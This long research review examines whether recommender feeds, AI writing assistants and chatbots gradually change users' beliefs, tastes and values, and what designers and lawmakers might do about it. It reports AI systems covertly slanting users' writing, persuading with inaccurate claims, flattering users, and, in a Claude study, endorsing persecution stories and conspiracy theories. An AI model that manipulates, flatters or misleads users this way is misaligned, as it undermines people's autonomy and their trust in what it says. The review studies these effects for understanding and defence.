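Two experiments on real feeds changed how people felt about their political opponents. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that worked without the platform's cooperation. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed.

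Piccardi and colleagues asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale called a feeling thermometer. Changing people's exposure to hostile posts shifted their ratings by about two points, with no detectable difference between supporters of the two parties.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and another added news from 95 credible sources. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points. The effect on the study's main index of hostility between parties was 0.027 standard deviations.

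Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points to reversing about two and a half years of growing hostility in the United States. This is a small part of the total increase, since at the rate they cite, the gap has widened by about 24 points in four decades. They expect a platform could achieve more by changing everybody's feed, because their extension didn't work on phones and couldn't affect what participants' friends posted. Politicians and journalists might also write calmer posts if such posts reached more people. This is plausible, but an experiment that changes only some people's feeds can't test it.

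### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason why switching off an algorithm might have little effect. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and one selected by its algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two for about seven weeks. Some stayed on the feed they were already using, while others had the algorithm switched on, or switched off as in the Meta experiment.

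Among about 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

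Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite shift. Sample size doesn't explain this, since more than 3,700 participants had started with the algorithm on.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed are part of the explanation. X's algorithm showed users more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. If they had then returned to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Users who had long relied on the algorithm also kept following the same accounts after the researchers turned it off.

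The two groups may also have differed from the start. X used the algorithm by default, so people with a chronological feed had made a deliberate choice. They were slightly older and better educated. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but couldn't do so for a trait such as a strong desire for control. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The results are from X in 2023, and another platform, or X under another owner, might push people in a different direction or not at all.

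### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, partly because they measured different things. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the algorithm changed opinions about current events but had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties or on which party people supported. People may form a view of a current event, such as a criminal investigation, within weeks, but many have supported the same party for decades. If the researchers had asked only about parties, they would have reported no political effect.

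The researchers also changed different parts of the feed. Piccardi and colleagues moved the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, the increase in political posts might have offset any benefit from the drop in uncivil ones. Finding no measurable effect also doesn't show that there was none. The effect of 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found is well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out.

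Finally, most experiments recruit people who have used a platform for years. If an app has already given Marta a love of history, an experiment that sorts its articles by date won't take that love away. Someone might see no change in her tastes and wrongly conclude that the app had never affected them. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of earlier Facebook use, although people who had joined more recently did not respond differently. To measure those effects, researchers would have to assign feeds to people who had never used the platform and follow them for years.

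Switching off a feed that never changed anyone's views would also have no effect, so not every null result is a sign of lasting influence. The X experiment makes lasting influence more credible because it tested switching the feed on as well as off, but it is one study of one platform, and the evidence for its main finding comes from about a quarter of its participants.

### Viewing, mood, belief and value

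These experiments support some claims about recommenders much better than others.

| What might change | Strength of the evidence that feeds change it | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| What people view and follow | Strong | People may view something without coming to prefer it |
| Mood | Weak, with very small effects | The largest study counted words and lasted a week |
| Beliefs and political opinions | Moderate for small changes on some topics | Many results are null, and most concern US politics |
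| Lasting tastes and values | Very weak | Hardly anyone has measured them directly |

The results on what people watch agree across platforms and methods. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Haroon and colleagues of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Adjusting the recommendations led people to watch more balanced news but did not change their attitudes.

Changes in viewing are a poor guide to what people want. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) argues that recommenders frustrate people's wishes about their own desires because they learn from uninformative behaviour. He gives a simplified formula in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted comment three times as much. The formula subtracts points for clickbait, but it doesn't account for someone like Marta, who reads celebrity gossip but wishes she didn't. A feed could double the amount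 of gossip she reads without making her value it any more.

Mood has been hard to change. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being over six months, and switching X's algorithm on or off did not significantly change people's satisfaction with their lives. Both results are averages, so feeds could still make some people miserable.

The evidence on belief is mixed even within single studies. In Liu and colleagues' rabbit-hole experiment, almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, but the more extreme videos did not affect how much they reported learning. Stray and colleagues devoted up to 15% of some people's feeds to news. Those people did no better on questions about the news but became less hostile to the other party, so a feed can apparently change political feelings without adding much knowledge. The answers about Trump's investigations and Zelensky probably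 combine beliefs about what happened with judgements of the people involved.

The question about policy priorities in the X experiment was the closest any of these experiments came to measuring values. Someone who cares more about crime in September than she did in July may have changed what she values, or she may have come to believe that crime is rising. Her survey answers wouldn't show which. Nobody showed the participants how the algorithm had selected their posts and then asked whether they stood by their new priorities, which would have helped establish whether the change was their own.

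Brown suggests another way recommendations could influence values. People learn about themselves partly from what others recommend, and a recommender might prompt someone to question who she is. That could help her understand herself, but if she can't see why the software chose something, she may draw the wrong conclusion. Marta might decide from a screen full of histories that she has always loved history, when the app was only recommending more of what had kept her reading in March. Brown's argument is philosophical, and these experiments don't test it.

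Averages could also hide larger changes in a few people. Nyhan and colleagues looked at 272 estimates for subgroups, defined by traits such as ideology and digital literacy, and found no significant effect in any of them. This makes a strong effect on any of those groups less likely, but it doesn't rule out effects on a few people who share a vulnerability the study didn't measure.

### How well did Krakauer and Morozov predict this?

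Krakauer predicted that recommenders would weaken people's ability to explore options and use their judgement, but none of these experiments tested that. When researchers removed the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram, they measured how long people used the platforms and what people thought about politics, but not whether people had become worse at finding things worth reading. People spent much less time on the platforms after the change, whereas Krakauer's lotus eaters wept when Odysseus dragged them away. If recommenders were as powerful as the lotus, we might expect people to have searched harder for what they had lost. But we can learn little from three months with a less absorbing feed about what ten years with the usual one has done to someone's judgement.

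The X experiment gives some support to Morozov's idea of invisible barbed wire. The algorithm suggested accounts, people chose to follow them, and those choices continued to affect what they saw after the algorithm was switched off. Users could reasonably feel that they had built their own feeds. The algorithm also raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. This resembles Morozov's claim that personalised systems can push different people in the same direction, although the algorithm affected Democrats' opinions very little.

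Morozov's broader forecast, that citizens would gradually lose their capacity for democratic debate, remains untested. Facebook users also got much of their like-minded content from friends and groups they had chosen, so any narrowing of what they saw was partly their own doing. Morozov's objection to governing people by adjusting what they see applies to the well-meant experiments too. Stray and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers openly discuss the ethics of changing political attitudes. But if a platform applied the same method to everybody, millions of people might become a little friendlier to their opponents without anyone having given them a reason to.

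## Do chatbots and writing assistants change beliefs and values over time?

A feed selects from what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes a reply for each user and a writing assistant adds words to the user's own sentences. Researchers have tested whether people's opinions change when these tools slip a view into their writing, argue for it openly, or agree with them. Most of these experiments involved a single short session, so they are better evidence that software can change an opinion than that it has gradually changed anyone's values.

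### Suggestions that appear while you type

Suppose Marta is writing to her local newspaper about the road charge. She types "In my view", and her writing assistant completes the sentence in grey text with an argument for the charge. She can press a key to accept the suggestion or keep typing.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked participants to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About 1,000 Americans wrote with an AI writing assistant, and another 507 wrote without one. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the researchers gave it hidden instructions to argue for one side.

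People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for social media as people who wrote alone. An assistant that criticised social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the people who finished fastest wrote the most slanted posts. But the assistant also affected people's answers to a survey afterwards. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants each shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations, in opposite directions.

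Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose assistant took their side, and 30% of those whose assistant took the opposite side, disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

The researchers chose a strong slant and a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so an ordinary assistant may well have less effect. They also asked people only after the task what they had thought before it, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. If this reflects a change in memory, then what Marta remembers thinking last year may be an unreliable check on her present opinions.

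Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others addressed this problem in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In one, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards its side, while people who wrote without one did not.

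In the other experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less, so the arguments themselves seem to account for only part of the effect.

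Williams-Ceci offered several possible explanations for the rest. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. People may also work out what they think partly by looking at what they wrote. If Marta does this after sending her letter, the assistant will have changed her opinion by influencing the text she uses as evidence of what she thinks.

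### Did warnings help?

In the experiment with four topics, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift.

Telling people afterwards resembles the test imagined for Ines, in which researchers would explain how her assistant chose what to say and see whether she changed her mind. These participants learned about the bias and kept their new opinions, perhaps because they stood by them on reflection. But most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters found its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". They may have accepted that the tool was biased but assumed that it had affected somebody else. Telling someone that a tool is biased is also weaker than showing her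 that her own answer has changed since last month.

Warnings have reduced AI systems' influence in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT persuaded participants less if they had first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people who were warned that an AI system could make mistakes took on less of its bias.

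One possible reason for the difference is that people can discount advice from an adviser they distrust. Marta's writing assistant gives her no advice to discount, and the sentence she ends up with is partly hers. But these experiments also used different warnings and topics, so this explanation is a guess.

### Arguing openly

A chatbot can also tell Marta directly why she should support the road charge. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of persuasion in 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated the statement again.

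The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. Conversations were also much more persuasive than written messages. With GPT-4o, for example, a conversation had a 41% larger effect than a 200-word message written by the same model.

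Facts, or claims that looked like facts, made the biggest difference to how persuasive the chatbot was. A chatbot told to provide facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told to "be as persuasive as you can". Some techniques from psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of a person's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. But emphasising facts made some models less accurate. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of that emphasis and not what persuaded people, because telling another model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

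*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the chatbots shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The chatbots' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they provided. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the chatbots to roughly the same length and speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

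These were paid participants who had agreed to discuss politics. Outside a survey, Marta might stop reading after the second long paragraph.

### How much does personalisation add?

One worry about gradual influence is that software can tailor it to each person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, some chatbots received the participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it. Others also used details such as her age, gender and party. Personalisation increased the chatbots' persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation increased it by more than one point.

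Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger effect. They had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 in short online debates, and randomly assigned each person a side to argue. In some debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

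When GPT-4 had personal data about the people it debated, their odds of moving closer to their opponent's view were 81.2% higher than when they debated an ordinary human. That figure is a change in odds, not the share of people who changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues report that, excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time.

But this comparison changes two things at once, since the opponent is a machine and also has personal data. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but in *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a calculation error. Personal data increased the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase.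 The experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none, so it doesn't contradict the much larger British study.

Message length may still be an important difference between the two studies. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left no room for dozens of facts. Choosing the right argument for a particular person might help more when messages are that short.

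Experiments on written messages have also had mixed results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's political messages, even when the researchers used more information about each reader. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports evidence that personalisation works in advertising. In the paper's last study, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike trainers to suit the personalities of 297 people. Appealing to someone's taste in holidays may be easier than finding an argument about taxation that will persuade them.

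For political opinions, then, knowing a few facts about a person has done little to make a single conversation more persuasive. But none of these experiments gave a chatbot months of data on what had already worked on the same person. The insurer's imaginary assistant had eight months of such data. It recorded which articles got Marta out of the house and adjusted what it sent her accordingly.

### Can people check the reasons?

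If a chatbot tells Marta that a road charge in another city made the buses faster, she can look up the figures or ask an opponent of the charge about them. She can change her mind if the figures turn out to be wrong, and if they are right, her belief can be as well founded as one she got from a newspaper. Open argument therefore threatens people's independence less than hidden influence does, even when it changes their views more.

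Colburn's test for covert influence shows the difference. Marta can say, "I support the charge because it speeds up the buses, and I heard that from a chatbot", and go on supporting it. But if she supports it because she saw the opinion in her own letter and took it for her own, she loses that reason once she realises that the assistant supplied the sentence. She would then have to find another reason or give up the opinion.

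People who could check a claim often don't. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is too short for anyone to verify 37 claims. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of false claims had almost no relationship with whether participants felt that the other side had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If people's opinions don't depend on whether the evidence is true, those opinions fail Elster's standard for beliefs, even though participants could read the arguments themselves.

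A chatbot told to persuade will also tend to leave out the best case for the other side. Marta would have to ask for that separately, as she would with a human campaigner. But when the chatbot argues openly, its claims stay in the chat, so someone can still find a mistake in them later.

### Moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgments, which are closer to values than political opinions are. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, they asked 53 people in Hong Kong to judge scenarios of wrongdoing, such as one in which a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale and then discussed it with a chatbot. For half the scenarios, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness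 if it was below five.

On average, the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly for the scenarios where the chatbot discussed only neutral topics.

These are large changes for a short chat, but the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. The neutral scenarios are an imperfect check for this drift because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Still, only 47 people returned for the follow-up, and only 26 of them had any ratings for the chatbot to raise.

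The title also overstates what the experiment measured. Someone might come to see excuses for one manager and still think nepotism is wrong. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently. To show that a value had changed, researchers would need to see the same shift in cases the chatbot had never discussed.

### What happens when a chatbot agrees?

Chatbots that learn from people's ratings can become sycophantic, so Ines may hear agreement more often than disagreement. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people spent a few minutes discussing a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a chatbot based on GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot an opinion and made it either extroverted or introverted.

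People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it took their side. Matching its personality to theirs had little or no benefit, and introverted participants rated the introverted chatbot as less trustworthy and competent. People apparently liked agreement rather than similarity in general.

A person who finds a chatbot persuasive hasn't necessarily changed her mind. If she agreed with it from the start, her view could change little, but agreement could still make her less careful. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people whose assistant took their side accepted more of its suggestions and were less likely to notice its slant.

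Agreement from a chatbot could also make people more certain of what they already think. Suppose Ines is mildly inclined to leave nursing, and after a month of encouragement she is sure of it. If researchers asked her only whether she wanted to leave, she would say yes both times and they would miss the change. They also need to ask how confident people are and how readily they would consider the other side.

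*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence that sycophantic AI affects how people relate to others. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to behave helpfully and considerately in conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure to sycophantic AI made contact with other people less satisfying. But people don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. Landes and colleagues, also cited in the paper, found that few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications.

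### How long do the effects last?

The follow-ups so far suggest that a conversation can leave a lasting trace, but that most of its effect on political opinions fades.

| Experiment | Contact with the AI | Last measurement | Effect at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | One post written with the assistant | Same session | About 0.2 standard deviations |
| Teng and colleagues | Four persuasive discussions | Two weeks | At least as large as at first |
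| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Conversation with GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% of the original |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One or more conversations | Five to ten months | About a seventh of the original |

In the last of these follow-ups, 2,782 people rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, people gave more money to the charity Save the Children when persuaded by AI than when persuaded by professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

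Even a small lasting effect could matter over many conversations. Suppose Marta's assistant moves her one point towards supporting road charges each week. If half of the accumulated shift fades each week, the total will never exceed two points, but if only a twentieth fades, it will approach 20. The effect of a year's use therefore depends heavily on how quickly each shift fades.

The follow-ups don't give a single rate of fading to use in this calculation. If 60% of the effect vanished every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but about a seventh remained. These were different experiments with different models, but much of the effect seems to fade early while a small part lasts. The calculation also assumes that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first, which seems doubtful if Marta has heard all the arguments by March.

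A short-lived influence can also have permanent consequences. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Even if Ines is enthusiastic about business for only two weeks, she has time to apply for a business course. She might then spend two years among business students, who would shape her tastes more than any chatbot had.

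### Five days of advice

To find out whether effects build up, researchers have to study the same people over several sessions. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot started afresh every day; for another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations; and for a third, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire each person had completed beforehand.

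In all the groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it more competent and useful. These measures rose by 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations a day, and about as quickly for people whose chatbot had no memory as for the others. People also became more willing to take the chatbot's advice.

Personalisation did affect some results. On the first day, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice than those with the ordinary one. The chatbot's memory can't explain this for the group with summaries, because there was nothing to remember yet. The researchers suggest that differences in the chatbots' instructions may be the reason. Over the week, the amount of personal information people shared grew fastest in the group with summaries, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did.

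After five days, participants in two of the groups had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The group whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not show this change. Akbulut and colleagues think this chatbot may have seemed more like a machine, and therefore less like a substitute for a friend. Across the study, participants also became more accepting of people who seek friendship from chatbots or confide in them.

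That is a change in what people consider acceptable, which is closer to a change in values than a higher rating for usefulness is. But every group used a chatbot, so we can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of thinking about relationships and answering the same questions every day. The researchers took their last measurements on the fifth day and didn't ask about moral or political opinions.

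Other studies of repeated use have mostly examined outcomes other than beliefs and values. Akbulut and colleagues describe a trial by Kirk and colleagues in which users saw a chatbot with access to earlier chats as more like a friend than a tool. The chatbot's memory had no effect on their social or emotional health.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives clearer evidence that repetition can change how people judge. Participants looked at groups of 12 faces and decided whether the faces were more sad or more happy overall. After each of 300 judgements, they saw a biased AI system's answer and could revise their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. The study measured a change in perception on a task where the researchers could calculate the right answer,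 but nobody can calculate how much Marta ought to care about animals.

### Real conversations with Claude

Experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers tell it to persuade or flatter. Sharma and colleagues instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, and classified the potential for disempowerment by whether it concerned a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

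Sharma and colleagues illustrate these with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her belief. It might instead press her to put economic needs above wildlife when she normally wouldn't, which would distort her value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her real position.

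Severe cases were rare and most often involved potential distortion of beliefs. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about them, without helping users work out what they valued. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

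Users tended to approve of conversations with the potential to disempower them, and automated scoring may not correct for that. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind used to score replies during training. Although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the higher score to the more disempowering of two answers. A developer who relied on such scores could therefore unintentionally reinforce the problem.

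Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Newer versions of Claude came out around that time, but the researchers don't claim they caused the rise. Different kinds of people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

A more basic limit is that the researchers, to protect privacy, analysed each chat separately and did not follow individual users. They define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and a single chat rarely shows what the user's values were a year earlier. They did find some cases of actual harm, in which users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and then acted on them, but these were dramatic enough to show up within one conversation. If Ines had talked to Claude, the chat in which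 it praised her drugs cupboard would probably have looked harmless.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies shows whether months of ordinary use change what people value. The follow-up after five to ten months measured policy opinions, and the chatbots in that experiment had instructions to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues used chatbots without such instructions, but only for five days. Teng and colleagues call for studies lasting months or years, because two weeks is too short to tell whether a moral judgement has settled or is still returning to what it was before.

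There is also little evidence about changes in taste like Marta's. The surveys asked about fracking, testing in schools and space exploration, not whether people still enjoyed long novels. A taste may be easier to change than a political opinion, because no party reminds Marta what she used to like and she hears no arguments against short histories. Or it may be harder, because she would still have to enjoy reading them.

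The available methods are poorly suited to detecting a change like Ines's, which happened over six months. A one-week experiment would miss most of it, and an analysis of single chats would treat it as hundreds of separate, friendly conversations about work.

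## What can users, designers and lawmakers do about it?

Most protection against bad influence starts when someone notices a problem, such as a false advertisement or a rigged contract, and reports it for an official to investigate. Marta and Ines have nothing to report. Their assistants used what they had learned about each woman to change her over many months, and both women like the result. A remedy for gradual influence therefore has to work when the influence is slow, personalised and welcome, and many otherwise sensible measures fail under those conditions.

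### A rule for choosing an assistant

Danaher offered users a rule for deciding whether to use an AI assistant, based on how many options they face and who made the assistant. If a person's options are manageable and she finds the provider's commercial motives or concentrated power abhorrent, she should probably avoid the assistant. If she has far too many options and no such objection, she has little to fear and much to gain. If she has too many options but does find the provider abhorrent, she has to weigh the risks herself.

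By this rule, Marta should let an assistant choose among thousands of novels, but she shouldn't let a company she despises choose between the two dentists in her neighbourhood. The rule is right to give more weight to help when choosing is harder, but an assistant also has the most power over a user in those cases. Marta can't tell which of the thousands of novels it left out, though she could easily notice if it left out one of the two dentists.

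The rule also covers only the decision to start. Ines opened her app for help with a badly run ward, and over some weeks the conversation shifted to her career. She would have had to apply the rule again when the subject changed, but she had no signal that it had changed. Examining the provider's motives also doesn't help much if the software learned to encourage her because encouragement earned good ratings.

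Danaher conceded that individual users could not deal with hypernudging by themselves, especially if a third party hijacked it, and that some regulation would be necessary. But he warned against a "narrative of helplessness", since people have no legal or moral duty to use an assistant.

His advice that unhappy users should veto an assistant's influence doesn't help Marta, who won't want to. She can partly get round this by committing early. If she decides in January to spend November without the assistant, she will take the break even though by then she sees no need for it. Ines's dated note about how she was willing to change her mind works the same way. Both methods take discipline and suit people who are already worried.

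### Morozov's case for politics

Danaher's rule helps a user decide whether an assistant is good for her. Morozov was more concerned with how her decision affects everyone else, and he thought giving individuals control over their data would leave the barbed wire in place. At the end of his MIT Technology Review essay, he proposed three alternatives.

First, people should treat the use of personal data to solve public problems as a political question, and sometimes accept more risk and inefficiency to preserve democracy. For example, Marta's city would still debate the road charge even if prompts on drivers' phones could reduce traffic sooner.

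Second, they should consider refusing to record their calories or movements at all. Morozov thought such boycotts might be justified if nothing else would make policymakers address the structural causes of problems like obesity. He compared them to refusing to drive or eat meat. He hoped that sharing data could come to trouble people, much as shoppers began to worry about who had made their cheap T-shirts.

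Morozov's third proposal was software that would act as an "electronic provocateur" instead of Lessig's electronic butler. For example, a fitness app would show its user how many people might lose their health insurance if everyone shared their exercise data with insurers, instead of showing her, as ordinary apps do, how much she could save by sharing hers.

A boycott works against personalisation, since an insurer with no data about Marta can't tailor anything to her. But like a strike, it needs many people to take part. Marta would be giving up something she enjoys, mainly for the benefit of strangers, and Morozov predicted that the few who refuse will pay higher premiums.

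The provocateur is better suited to countering influence that people like, because it interrupts users even when they have no complaint. But Morozov offered no evidence that it would change anyone's mind, and the app's developers would have to decide which consequences to show. Showing those consequences often enough to the right people would also be a nudge. A company that makes its money from engagement seems unlikely to build a provocateur, although a public library might.

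### What designers could build in

The simplest design measure is a switch that turns personalisation off. The feed experiments suggest that the switch comes too late for many people, since X users kept following the accounts that its algorithm had led them to. New users might gain more from the switch, but they have no reason yet to look for it.

Letting users control a chatbot's memory may also have mixed results. Judging by Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, withholding a user's profile should reduce flattery, but people in Akbulut and colleagues' study grew closer to a chatbot without memory about as quickly as to the others. Deleting the memory could also destroy Ines's best evidence of what happened to her. She would be better off with separate controls for what the assistant may use and what she can read. Then she could stop it from drawing on February's conversations and still look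 them up in July.

Designers can also make the assistant show alternatives. Xu and colleagues recommend this when the software may start making a person's decisions for her. They also say the assistant should help the user reason instead of giving her conclusions, and should never present one option as the caring one. Such an assistant would mention daytime nursing jobs whenever Ines talked about leaving the ward. This is one of the more promising measures, because it applies at every step of a slow change and doesn't depend on her noticing anything. Somebody still has to decide which alternatives to list, which is easier for nursing jobs than for ways to live. Xu and colleagues do not test whether listing alternatives slows a change in preferences.

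Recording a user's opinion before an AI system helps her write does little by itself to protect that opinion. Participants in Williams-Ceci's study had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, and the slanted assistant still shifted them. The record becomes useful when the user is shown it again. If Marta had recorded her opinion of the road charge in the spring, the software could show it to her after she finished her letter and ask what had changed her mind.

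#### Separate jobs for people and software

Buijsman and colleagues collected evidence on a more thorough version of this idea, in which the person and the software do different jobs. In one study they cite, consultants who let a language model write the first draft of a report solved problems 23% less well than consultants who wrote their own. By contrast, a Swedish breast screening trial saved work and improved cancer detection by replacing one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system. The remaining radiologist and the system read each scan independently, and either could send the patient for further tests. Drivers likewise kept their normal reaction times when software only nudged the pedal and the steering wheel, whereas drivers who trusted a self-driving system reacted more slowly.

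In the arrangements that worked, people did the task themselves rather than correcting a machine. By analogy, Marta should draft her letter before asking for criticism. But these studies measured quality, reaction times and the detection of cancer. Someone can later discover that a radiologist missed a tumour, but no comparable test shows whether Marta ought to prefer histories.

For the same reason, warnings of failure don't carry over well. Buijsman and colleagues suggest alerting users when a case looks unlike the data a system learned from, since the system is less reliable on such cases. They doubt that explanations help, at least with current techniques, because people who receive them don't get better at spotting wrong answers. An alert could help Ines with the salary figures, but not with her new ambition, which isn't a malfunction that software could detect.

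To protect values, they propose "positive friction", small obstacles that make people stop and reflect, though they say researchers still need to establish whether it helps. Their argument suggests using it early. A person who has lost a skill may recover it once she stops using the software. A changed value is harder to notice and undo, because she then has two inconsistent sets of values and no obvious way to tell which is hers. For Ines, the time to interrupt was February, when the assistant first praised her talent for management.

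They also want systems to adapt to each user's values, so that users don't end up adapting to the system's. That would help people whose culture the software represents badly, but it is less useful when a user's values are already changing. An assistant that tracked Ines's values would have supported nursing in January and business in July, and by this standard it would have succeeded both times.

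#### Noticing a pattern without labelling a person

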